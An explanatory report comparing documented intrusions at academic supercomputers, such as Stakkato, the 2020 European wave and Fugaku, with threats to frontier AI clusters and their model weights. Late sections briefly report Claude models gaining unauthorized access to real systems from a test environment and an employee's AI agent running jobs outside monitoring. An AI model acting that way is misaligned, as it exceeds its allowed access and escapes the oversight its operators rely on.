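# What academic supercomputer intrusions do and do not predict about threats to frontier AI clusters

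## What is being compared, and how does an intruder move through a cluster?

A modern supercomputer is a cluster, meaning many separate servers connected so closely that one program can run across many of them at once. Universities and national laboratories have run such machines for decades, and intruders have been breaking into them for much of that time. The companies that build the most capable AI models now train them on clusters of much the same design. The academic break-ins left an unusually full public record, so they are a natural starting point for predicting the threats AI companies face. How well they predict those threats depends on how similar the two kinds of site are.

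This report compares open high-performance computing (HPC) centers with frontier AI clusters. An open HPC center gives researchers from many institutions accounts on shared machines. A frontier AI cluster is a large group of AI accelerators on which a company trains or runs its most capable models. The accelerators are mostly GPUs, graphics chips that also suit the arithmetic of AI.

### The parts of a cluster

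*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a reference design that covers most HPC systems. The easiest way to learn its parts is to follow one researcher's job through them.

The researcher starts at a login node, the server that users connect to before submitting work to the rest of the cluster. Login nodes are exposed to the outside network, unlike most of the machine. Many people use a login node at once to edit code and check results. By default, each user can see which programs the others are running, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024), a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center.

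The researcher submits a job from the login node to the scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to compute nodes, the servers that do the calculating. Slurm is the usual scheduler in research computing, and Kubernetes, which came out of the cloud industry, has a similar function. A compute node has the same components as an ordinary computer, often with GPUs added, and a system may have anywhere from a handful of nodes to tens of thousands.

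A fast internal network joins the compute nodes and lets one node read and write another's memory directly, which is a large part of why the cluster behaves like a single machine. Guo and colleagues point out that this traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and lose the protections the kernel provides.

Programs, data and results sit on a shared file system that all the compute nodes can reach, which can hold petabytes (thousands of terabytes) or more. The file system usually does little to verify users' identities. Each node's operating system enforces the permissions, so an intruder who can attach their own machine to the file system gets complete control of everything on it.

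Finally, administrators control the cluster's servers through an internal management network. Many servers carry a small controller that works independently of the main processor and operating system. An administrator can use it to switch a frozen machine off and on or to install a different operating system. This control makes the management network an attractive target for intruders, though ordinary users have no reason to reach it.

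Operators build all of this for speed, which often conflicts with security. Prout and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose patches slowed machines by 15 to 40 percent. They also note that the standard libraries for parallel programs don't encrypt their messages or check which process is on the other end. As a result, the parts of the machine accept much of what they receive from one another without checking it, which does little harm until an intruder is inside.

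### Keys, passphrases and root

Users normally reach a login node through SSH ("secure shell"), a protocol for logging in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection. SSH supports passwords, but many centers now require an SSH key instead.

An SSH key is a pair of files. The user keeps the private half and adds the public half to the server's list of keys that may open the account. At login, the user's machine proves that it holds the matching private half. As NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* explained in 2015, any person or program with the private half can log in and do whatever the account allows.

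A passphrase protects against this by encrypting the private key file, so a thief who copies the file cannot use it without knowing or guessing the phrase. But passphrases are often optional. The setup instructions at ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, show a prompt that accepts an empty reply for "no passphrase". Automated processes usually use unencrypted keys, because nobody is there to type a passphrase.

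JASMIN's *SSH public key authentication*, a help page from a British research computing facility, makes the usual case for keys over passwords. An attacker who controls a server can learn any password a user types there. A private key stays on the user's own machine, and an attacker needs both the key file and its passphrase to use it. The same page then advises people who log in from several places to copy the private key to each of them. This advice is practical, but it weakens the argument for keys, since a key on a shared server is only as safe as that server.

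Users need some pressure to change their habits. Ponce and van Zon (2023), in *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing*, tracked the switch from passwords to keys at SciNet, the University of Toronto's supercomputing group. In early October 2021, 38 percent of users logged in with keys. After three months of courses and drop-in sessions, 89 percent did, and the share reached 100 percent only in the week SciNet turned passwords off.

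An intruder also looks for root, the administrator account on Linux systems. An ordinary account can read and change its own files and whatever others have shared with it. An intruder with root can read, alter or destroy everything on the machine and install hidden ways back in. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on how a cluster is configured, root on one compute node may amount to root on all of them.

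### How an intrusion proceeds

In security, lateral movement means using access to one machine or account to reach others. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists logging in over SSH with a valid account as one method. It also says that intruders who use real credentials and the system's own tools may be harder to notice than those who bring their own software.

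Suppose a physicist has accounts at two open HPC centers, and malware on her laptop copies her private key, which has no passphrase. The intruder logs in to the first center as her, and the login is technically valid.

The intruder now has access to her files and her group's shared data, and can run programs. Being able to run programs is more useful here than on an office network, where an unfamiliar program is a warning sign. Nearly every HPC user writes code of some kind, as Prout and colleagues stress, so unfamiliar programs are normal on a cluster.

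The intruder then tries to get root, or administrator, access. This step is called privilege escalation, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says it commonly exploits system weaknesses, misconfigurations and software vulnerabilities. The break-in may go no further than a user account. Ponce and van Zon note that the damage from a stolen user account can stay within that account, whereas a stolen administrator account puts many users or the whole system at risk. An unpatched flaw can let an intruder with a user account gain administrator access.

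With root, the intruder can collect other people's credentials. Home directories may contain private keys, some without passphrases. A tampered login program can record passwords as users type them. Running machines also hold credentials in memory, which *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019), a study that models credential theft as a contagion across a network, calls "credential residue". SSH also keeps a file of the servers each user has connected to, which may show the intruder where to go next. NIST recommends scrambling the names in that file for this reason.

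The intruder then tries the harvested keys elsewhere. The physicist's key may open her account at the second center, and the keys of a few hundred other users may open their accounts there too. The intruder then repeats the sequence at the second center. NIST judged that many organizations have so much SSH access between machines that an attack could probably spread to most servers after taking the first few. NIST was describing access within a single organization, but SSH access can also connect research centers, because some researchers have accounts at more than one.

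An intruder needs a technical flaw only to gain root access, and sometimes a careless configuration is enough. For the other steps, the intruder uses logins that look legitimate.

### What the two kinds of site share

An intruder who knew an open HPC center well would recognize much of a frontier AI cluster. Some open centers already train large AI models. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic et al., 2025) describes Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre with 10,752 NVIDIA GPUs, a fast internal network and a traditional shared file system. Users submit training jobs through Slurm, and the center is adding Kubernetes for other AI work.

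AI companies use the vocabulary of supercomputing and much of its software. OpenAI calls its training clusters supercomputers in a job advertisement for engineers to run them with Kubernetes. When NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that it had bought the company behind Slurm, it said that more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers use the scheduler, as do developers of large AI models. NVIDIA has an interest in promoting Slurm, but there is other evidence that AI companies use it. Lockwood, in *System architecture*, records that the GPU rental firms CoreWeave and Nebius both built ways to run Slurm on top of Kubernetes, and that job listings at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab mention both Slurm and Kubernetes.

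Clusters that run the same software share its flaws. When researchers disclosed a Slurm vulnerability in 2020 that could leak information between users, every site running an affected version had the same problem, whatever it was computing. The Lincoln Laboratory machines avoided the leak because their administrators had already hidden users' processes from one another. However, Schuppli and colleagues say that publicly funded centers work under tighter limits on staff and resources than the leading commercial ones, so a company may be able to afford defenses that a university cannot.

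### Model weights and checkpoints

On a frontier AI cluster, an intruder would find different things on the storage, including model weights. The weights are an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and whoever copies them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organization RAND, explains that a copy of the weights is so valuable because they are the end product of the training data, computing power and research that went into the model. The report cites 2023 estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that investment but still needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the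 weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which is a lot to move unnoticed, but they are still a set of files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind them, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company can gather its weights onto a few secured servers, but it can't do the same with what its researchers know.

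During training, however, the weights are spread across many files. A run on thousands of GPUs can fail because of a single bad node, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume. Schuppli and colleagues report that checkpoints can add up to terabytes across thousands of files, which the center has to keep for some time. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model, and anyone with root on a node that can read the checkpoint storage could access it before the company releases the model.

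### Four points of comparison and one test

Similar machines can be broken into in different ways. The physicist's case depended at least as much on who she was and where else she had accounts as on the hardware. So a comparison between open HPC centers and frontier AI clusters has to cover the users, the attackers, their motive, and the asset they could take. Intruders move from one system to another through users' accounts. An attacker's skill and patience determine which defenses will hold. Motive and asset determine what happens once the intruder is in, since someone who wants free computing time to mine cryptocurrency has to keep programs running, while someone who wants a file can copy it and leave.

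A pattern from past university intrusions carries over to an AI cluster only if the condition that produced it also holds there. We therefore need to work out why something kept happening at universities before asking whether it will happen at a company.

For example, a researcher with accounts at several centers may use the same password at all of them because it is easier to remember. An intruder with root at one center can then record the password and use it to log in at another. This depends on one person having accounts at separately run sites, and on the second site accepting a password with no further proof.

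At a frontier AI cluster, the first condition mostly does not hold. An engineer at one AI company does not normally have an account on a competitor's cluster, so a password stolen at one company would not normally give an intruder access to the other. The second condition depends on the company. McKay's news report on a 2024 OpenAI statement, *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, puts the identity system first among the components that protect the company's research clusters. If an identity system also requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware token, a stolen password is not enough to log in.

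People still reuse passwords after they join an AI company. An engineer may have accounts with shops, forums and former employers, any of which may leak a password that also works at the office. An intruder could therefore use a leaked password to get into an AI company from outside, wherever the company accepts a password alone. But reused passwords don't let intruders move from one company's cluster to the next, which is what made them so useful to intruders in academia.

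## What happened in the known supercomputer intrusions?

In 2004, intruders in one of the best-known early series of supercomputer break-ins were already using passwords that worked at more than one research center.

### Research networks in 2004

In the spring of 2004, intruders broke into Unix machines at a number of American universities and laboratories. Some of the machines belonged to TeraGrid, a US project that linked several supercomputing centers so researchers could use them together. Stanford University warned its staff that April about how the attackers worked. They logged in with passwords they had cracked or recorded, used known flaws in Linux and Solaris to get root access, and then installed software that hid them from administrators.

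Leif Nixon of Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre, which also had break-ins, later described the series in *The Stakkato Intrusions*, titled after the intruder's online name. Much of the spread came from tampered copies of SSH that recorded passwords. When a researcher logged in from a compromised center to another center, the intruder got a working password for the next machine.

The aim of the intrusions is still unclear. In 2009 US prosecutors charged a Swedish man over intrusions at NASA and at Cisco, the network equipment maker, whose source code had leaked in 2004. The charges covered only some of the intrusions in the series. For most of the research sites, the damage seems to have been the work of rebuilding machines and replacing passwords.

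### Europe in May 2020

Intruders also used stolen logins in the wave of attacks in May 2020. On 11 May the operators of ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer before ARCHER2, closed it to users after finding that someone had exploited its login nodes. On the same day bwHPC, which coordinates research computing in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, announced that five clusters were offline because of security incidents. Centers in Jülich, Dresden and Garching closed machines later that week. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which now runs Alps, cut off outside access on 16 May.

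The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centers, gave the best public description of the intrusions. It described two incidents, and in both the intruders used compromised SSH credentials to move from one victim to the next. Some of their logins came from university and research networks in Poland and China that had probably been compromised too.

EGI identified the purpose of only one of the incidents, which was to mine Monero. Monero is a cryptocurrency that is profitable to mine on ordinary processors if someone else pays for the electricity, and its transactions are hard to trace. The intruders used some of the captured machines for mining, others to relay the miners' traffic so that compute nodes did not have to connect to the internet directly, and others as stepping stones for their own connections. In one case, a scheduled task ran the miner only at night,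 when administrators were less likely to notice the load.

EGI listed the purpose of the other incident as unknown. The intruders hid two small programs in a system directory meant for fonts. One gave root access to whoever ran it, and the other removed traces from the logs. The purpose is hard to establish partly because the missing log entries would show what the intruders did with their access.

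Press reports often described the whole wave as cryptocurrency mining, which went further than EGI did. Several of the machines were running COVID-19 research, which led to speculation about espionage, but the published traces don't settle the question. It is also uncertain whether one group was responsible. Chris Doman of the security firm Cado Security said that matching file names and network addresses suggested a common attacker, but noted that nobody had confirmed it. He also thought the intruders had probably used a Linux flaw from 2019 to get root access.

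The centers couldn't tell legitimate logins from the attackers', so they had to treat every credential as suspect. ARCHER's operators cancelled all existing passwords and SSH keys and required a stricter login when the machine came back online. Legitimate users lost access until then, and for most of them the lost time was probably the main harm from the intrusion.

### The Tianjin claim

In February 2026 an anonymous account called FlamingChina began offering data that it said came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China. The center provides computing to thousands of customers, including some in aerospace and defense. The seller said the collection exceeded 10 petabytes and priced full access at hundreds of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency. CNN reported on the offer in April.

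The seller also said that access came through a compromised VPN, the service that lets remote users join an internal network, and that a set of hijacked machines then extracted the data over about six months. Nobody outside has confirmed any of this.

Analysts could check only the samples. Those who reviewed them for CNN found the kinds of files they would expect at a supercomputing center, including technical documents and simulations of military equipment. CNN could not verify where the files came from.

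A convincing sample of a few files doesn't prove that the seller holds 10 petabytes, and someone asking for that much money has a strong reason to exaggerate. The files might also have come from one of the center's customers, who would have copies of their own work. It seems plausible that some genuine material was stolen, but the claimed volume and method rest on the seller's word.

If the claim is even partly true, this would be the only one of these cases in which someone targeted a supercomputer for its files and tried to sell them. That is much closer to stealing model weights than mining Monero is, which makes the case quite relevant to frontier AI clusters.

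### Lengau in May 2026

In May 2026, an intruder also breached Lengau, a supercomputer at South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, which gives computing time to researchers across the country. This report treats the breach only as another intrusion at an open HPC center.

### Fugaku in November 2026

The Fugaku intruder got in through the operators' systems without needing a researcher's login. The Fugaku case is therefore the most useful of these for thinking about AI companies, which also have operators but have far fewer outside users.

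Fugaku is a supercomputer in Kobe, developed by RIKEN, a government-backed research institute, and Fujitsu. It can do about 442 quadrillion calculations a second, and in June 2020 it ranked first in the world on four benchmarks. It has been open to outside users since March 2021. 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a Japanese news article on the breach, reports that Fugaku is part of HPCI, a national scheme that connects the computers and storage of Japanese universities and research institutes over a fast network. Researchers who use Fugaku therefore often have reason to connect from it to machines elsewhere.

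RIKEN published reports on 16 and 20 November and gave a further account to a science ministry committee on 3 December.

#### From a status page to the operations network

RIKEN ran a public web dashboard that showed Fugaku's operating status. Between 10 and 13 November, the intruder used it as a foothold to reach the internal network from which staff operate the machine. The intruder took control of several servers there and planted or altered scripts on some of them.

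RIKEN changed its explanation of how this was possible. Its first report said that RIKEN was still investigating the method, but listed fixing "exploited software vulnerabilities" first among the planned repairs. By 3 December, RIKEN had concluded that the intruder had exploited no software vulnerability, so installing every available patch would not have kept the intruder out. The intruder had instead used a combination of individual settings, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). The news accounts don't name the settings.

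A misconfiguration of this kind is hard to find in advance because each setting may look harmless when an administrator checks it alone. On 5 November, five days before the earliest known intrusion, Japan's national cybersecurity office circulated a warning about attacks on businesses in general, not about Fugaku. The office said that attackers appeared to be searching internet-facing sites on a large scale, probably with the help of AI, and urged organizations to expose as little as possible.

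Japan's science minister, Yoshihiro Seki, told a press conference on 17 November that RIKEN had reported the theft of keys that give administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku (日本時事新聞, *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件*, 2026). This may be the most serious detail in the whole case, because it means the intruder may have been able to get root on Fugaku itself.

#### What the intruder took

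RIKEN found traces showing that the intruder had collected and moved 430 credentials from users' home directories on Fugaku. The credentials were SSH private keys and similar files that researchers kept there to connect to supercomputers and cloud services run by others, not to log in to Fugaku itself.

Of the 430 keys, 233 (54 percent) had no passphrase, so anyone with a copy could log in wherever the matching account accepted a key alone.

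The intruder tried some of the stolen credentials on other systems, but it is unclear whether any attempt succeeded. RIKEN's first and third reports describe attempts to connect. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026), which covers the second report, describes traces of outside connections made with some of the credentials. RIKEN has not named the systems.

The intruder also reached the records of up to 4,222 Fugaku users. At first RIKEN listed only names, email addresses and user IDs. Four days later, after using AI to help analyze its logs, it added postal addresses, affiliations, phone numbers and the type of identity document each person had shown. It found no evidence that the identity documents themselves had leaked or that anyone had misused the personal records, but it decided to treat the records as leaked.

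The intrusion may also have exposed the names and email addresses of up to 375 users of another machine, Rikyu. Rikyu is RIKEN's new supercomputer for AI in science, with 1,600 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and it had been in full operation for less than a month when the intrusion began. Its hardware is much closer to a frontier AI cluster's than Fugaku's is. But the exposure came from the user authentication system, where RIKEN kept records for both machines, and RIKEN has not reported that the intruder got into Rikyu itself. The two groups of users together make up the 4,597 people in most headlines.

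RIKEN says the data the intruder may have taken includes files that users had stored on Fugaku. In its December account, it still had no specific evidence that research results had left the network.

#### Detection and response

An outside company that maintains Fugaku's operations system noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November, according to Jiji Press's *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (2026). By then the intruder had been inside for about two days.

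| Time (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Earliest known activity by the intruder |
| 12 November | The contractor notices suspicious traffic |
| 13 November, 16:33 | RIKEN confirms the intrusion |
| 13 November, 20:59 | RIKEN reports it to the science ministry |
| 13 November, 22:07 | RIKEN isolates the system the intruder came through |
| 14 November, 04:30 | RIKEN stops Fugaku's service and blocks outside access |
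| 14 November, 20:20 | RIKEN replaces the administrators' keys |
| 15 November, 10:51 | RIKEN informs the other HPCI institutions |
| 15 November, 16:18 | RIKEN emails users, stops all jobs and disables every user's login key |
| 16 November | RIKEN announces the intrusion publicly |

RIKEN shut down Fugaku within twelve hours of confirming the break-in, which is reasonably quick, but took two days to warn users. For the stolen keys, the delay in warning users mattered more. RIKEN could disable logins to Fugaku, but if a key also opened an account at another university, only the key's owner or that university could cancel it, and neither could act before learning of the theft.

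The news appeared on X before the public announcement. *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问* (钱, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described posts from 15 November about RIKEN's email to users, including claims that secret keys might have leaked. RIKEN confirmed that the email was genuine.

Other institutions then had to protect their own systems against keys stolen from a machine they did not run. Kyoto University turned on multi-factor login for its supercomputer on the day the breach became public, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nikkei Asia's reporting.

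According to the same summary, Fugaku's operating budget for fiscal 2026 was about 14 billion yen ($88 million), of which about 13 billion went to electricity, utilities and other running costs. RIKEN acknowledged that its spending on security was small by comparison. This suggests that few people had the job of looking for faults in how the systems fitted together. Because the breach came from a fault of that kind, more money would not necessarily have prevented it.

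Fugaku was still offline in early December. RIKEN says it will decide on a restart only after it has separated its public services from the management network, rebuilt the affected servers and reviewed its network layout. It also plans AI-based security measures and an investigation committee with outside experts. Because it relies on a contractor for maintenance, it will also set a new division of duties for emergencies. Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, had already asked whether RIKEN had properly isolated its important internal systems from those open to the internet, and the planned separation suggests that it had not.

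Nobody has publicly identified the intruder or the motive. Collecting hundreds of keys and trying some of them looks like preparation for breaking into other sites, and none of the reports mention cryptocurrency mining. But the intruder had only about three days before RIKEN closed the way in, and someone who wanted research data or free computing time might have started the same way.

### What recurs

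The 2004, 2020 and Fugaku intrusions have enough detail to compare. The Tianjin entries in the table are the seller's claims except where marked.

| Case | Way in | Spread | Apparent aim | Detection | Damage | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraGrid and other sites, 2004 | Cracked or recorded passwords | Tampered SSH programs captured logins to other sites | Unclear; source code in Cisco's case | Sites found compromised machines and warned others | Rebuilt machines, replaced passwords | Motive for most of the break-ins |
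| European centers, 2020 | Stolen SSH credentials | From center to center with more stolen credentials | Monero mining in one incident | Centers found misuse within days of one another | Closed machines, new credentials for all users | Aim of the other incident; whether one group did both |
| Tianjin, 2026 | Compromised VPN | Hijacked machines drew out data | Sale of files | Public offer of samples | Over 10 petabytes; analysts found the samples plausible | Origin, volume and method |
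| Fugaku, 2026 | Public status page and a combination of settings | Through the operations network; stolen keys tried elsewhere | Unclear; the intruder collected keys | Contractor noticed suspicious traffic | 430 credentials, up to 4,597 people's records, weeks offline | Intruder, motive, success at other sites |

All three well-documented cases involved stolen credentials. In 2004 and 2020, intruders used them to get in, while the Fugaku intruder got in another way and then took credentials for other sites. If one of those keys did open an account at another university, that university's logs would show an ordinary login by a known researcher, much as the European centers' logs did in 2020. An unusual break-in at one center can therefore lead to a stolen-key case at another, so counting cases by how intruders got in probably understates how much weaknesses other than stolen credentials matter.

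Money features less regularly in these cases than their reputation suggests. Cryptocurrency mining is firmly established in only one of EGI's two incidents, and the Tianjin seller wanted payment for files, not free computing time. In the other cases, investigators know far more about how the intruders moved than about what they wanted.

The centers' responses have varied much less. When an intruder may have root access and many other users' keys, a center can't easily block only the intruder, so it blocks all users. ARCHER's operators did this in 2020 and RIKEN did it in 2026, and thousands of researchers lost access each time.

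## Who uses each kind of cluster?

When RIKEN disabled every login key on Fugaku, it locked out as many as 4,222 people, many of them employed by other institutions. It couldn't ask a few managers which logins were genuine, as a company might. An open HPC center verifies a person's identity when they apply for an account, and afterwards identifies them mostly by username.

### An open center's users

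The center doesn't control the laptops its users log in from. A laptop may belong to the researcher or to her university, and the center can't detect malware on it or make her install updates. If someone steals her key, the center's first sign of the theft may be the intruder's login.

Many researchers also have accounts at several sites and keep them for years. Someone who got an account as a doctoral student may still use it two or three jobs later, with copies of the key left on old machines. Each extra site or copy gives an intruder another place to steal that person's access.

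These habits also make a stolen login hard to spot. A researcher who connects from another country at 3 a.m. may be at a conference. In 2020 some of the intruders' logins came from university networks, where a center expects its users to be.

Schuppli and colleagues, who work at CSCS, say their users' goals are generally well aligned with the center's own. If that's right, a misused account there is more likely to have been stolen than to belong to a hostile researcher.

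### How many people can reach a company's weights?

At an AI company, the people with access are mostly employees or contractors, and they work on laptops the company has set up. Anthropic is the best documented case. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, it listed control over the software on employees' machines and a rule that two people must authorize sensitive actions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk report, Anthropic also uses hardware security keys, approves individual devices, and requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour.

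All this makes a copied credential less useful by itself, so an intruder has more reason to take over the employee's computer. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weight theft, describes that route in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. An attacker sends an employee a message or lures them to a website, runs code on their computer, and moves from there to the servers that hold the weights.

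AI companies say little about how many employees such an attack could start from. One reason may be that the details would help an attacker. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that most evidence about insider threats be submitted to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit it.

The most specific public numbers on insiders come from an argument on the forum LessWrong in November 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety commitments, promised strong protection against most attackers but excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to counting cloud companies' staff as insiders. He thought the definition would then cover some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked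 had assumed 50 to 100.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights, and that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside. He had been thinking only of people with permission to access the weights themselves. He asked around but couldn't explain why the policy used the broader phrase "systems that process model weights".

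Both figures are guesses made during an argument about wording, so I wouldn't rely much on either. They differ because far fewer people have permission to open the weights than can log in to, or physically touch, a machine that handles them. That difference matters because an intruder may be able to start with the access of anyone in the larger group.

The size of that group matters because an intruder needs only one member's account. Nevo calls insider risk a numbers game, and the same is true of stolen access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people loses control in a year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 5 to 10 percent for 50 to 100 people, 86 to 95 percent for 2,000 to 3,000, and over 98 percent for Fugaku's 4,222.

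The 1 in 1,000 risk is invented, and real thefts are not independent, since one compromised server can yield hundreds of keys. But if a company's managed devices cut each person's risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one theft among 2,000 to 3,000 people falls to between 18 and 26 percent under the same formula. A company with a long access list can therefore be harder to get into than a university with a shorter one.

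### How closed is a company's cluster?

Anthropic spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Corporate clusters are therefore less closed than the usual description suggests, at least in Anthropic's case, because the computing is not all in one building full of the company's own staff. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives details from the suppliers' filings. SpaceX's prospectus records $1.25 billion a month for capacity across two data-center clusters, and the data-center company TeraWulf has a twenty-year lease for a campus in Kentucky that will come into use in 2027 and 2028.

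Some of these sites may not hold weights. However, a provider that serves a model from its own data centers needs copies there, and Habryka inferred from the number of cloud regions offering Claude that its weights sit in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft facilities. The number of hosts seems to have grown quickly. As recently as October 2023, OpenAI said it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

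#### Cloud staff

People disagree about whether a cloud company's employees can access a customer's weights. Another participant in the LessWrong argument pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can access customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. On this view, physical access to a server would not let a technician reach the weights.

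Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He also cited an Anthropic paper on the protections a data center would need against such an attack. He said most of those protections were not yet standard practice.

I think both views can be right because they concern different attackers. Amazon's design is meant to stop an individual operator, and it should also stop an intruder who has stolen that operator's login. Habryka was worried about a corporate espionage team with an executive's backing and free access to the machines. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. Amazon's design is the more relevant evidence for the ordinary intrusions in the supercomputer record, which start from somebody's login.

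This evidence covers only one provider, though. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, said that the company extends the same protections to all its cloud environments. But ai.rud.is reports that, according to the August 2026 risk report, weights are getting harder to protect partly because new computing capacity is at providers of uneven security maturity.

#### Contractors and evaluators

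The largest group of outsiders has much weaker access. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors could use Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

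A contractor on such a platform can use a model but can't run programs on the cluster or open the model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable at the time, but did not reach the weights, customer data or the core networks. The separation between using a model and having its weights therefore held during an actual breach, which is more reassuring than a written policy.

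Anthropic's reliance on outsiders is typical of AI labs. Labs commonly use third-party contractors for tasks such as model testing, according to the Financial Review, which Jungco cites in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

| Group | Reported size | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Fugaku users | Up to 4,222 | Log in and run their own programs |
| Rikyu users | Up to 375 | Log in and run their own programs |
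| People with access to systems that process Claude's weights | 50–100 or 2,000–3,000, depending on the definition | Ranges from touching a machine to opening the weights |
| Vendor workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms | About 50,000 | Converse with models |

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes need more access than a chat interface provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for giving them more, but says this can raise the risk of leaks. It also says that an evaluator who reviews several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. This is the closest corporate equivalent I can find to the physicist with accounts at two centers, but it is only partly similar. The concern is about what evaluators remember, and a company can let them run tests through a controlled interface without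 giving them any files.

An outside evaluator's mistakes can also cause security incidents for an AI company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company traced the incidents to a misconfiguration in that environment. None involved stolen weights, but Anthropic had to rely on another organization's network settings, much as a university has to rely on the security of the other centers its researchers use.

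#### Remote staff and suppliers

Companies that hire remotely can be less sure who is using their computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the company's laptop running at a US address and the real worker controls it from abroad. Because the company approved the laptop and the login is valid, checks on either will pass. According to the agenda, the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are insufficient against this.

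Suppliers get code onto the cluster without having an account. Nevo calls machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and says common tools for training models pull in enormous numbers of other people's software packages. GPU firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip, usually goes unaudited. Companies and universities are in much the same position in this respect, since both run a lot of software they didn't write and can't fully check.

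### What a company can notice

Like an open center's users, a company's research teams run new code all the time. Anthropic's controls include allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs and is hard to apply to people whose job is to try new ones. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, so even the programmer may not recognize all of it.

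A company knows more about the people who use its cluster than a supercomputing center does. It knows what project an engineer works on, where she lives and which laptop she uses, and it can call her manager. It can also compare her activity on the cluster with her email and office logins. A supercomputing center would need help from a user's university to do the same. A login that looks ordinary at Fugaku could therefore look suspicious to a company that monitors logins.

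The user of a frontier AI cluster can be an employee's AI agent. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report describes a case where an employee's agent worked outside monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and people noticed only after a large number of jobs had disappeared. Anthropic says its after-the-fact monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee or all usage on such clusters.

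A company's cluster is closed in the sense that the company restricts who may run programs on it, but people outside that group can also make mistakes that help an intruder. The academic intrusions were so easy to start because of who could run programs on those clusters, and a company has far more control over that.

### Public machines with AI users

Some machines combine an open center's users with the kind of hardware AI companies use. The fullest account comes from CSCS, which has given the Swiss AI research community access to its Alps supercomputer since 2023. Schuppli and colleagues describe how those users differ from the physicists and climate scientists the center was used to serving.

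The paper says that the security and ethical issues of machine learning users are not exclusive to them or "absolutely novel", though it earlier lists "novel challenges" that come with machine learning, including particular confidentiality needs and possible misuse of the infrastructure. Its examples help to reconcile the two statements, because most are old kinds of attack in a community that is larger, faster-moving and more visible.

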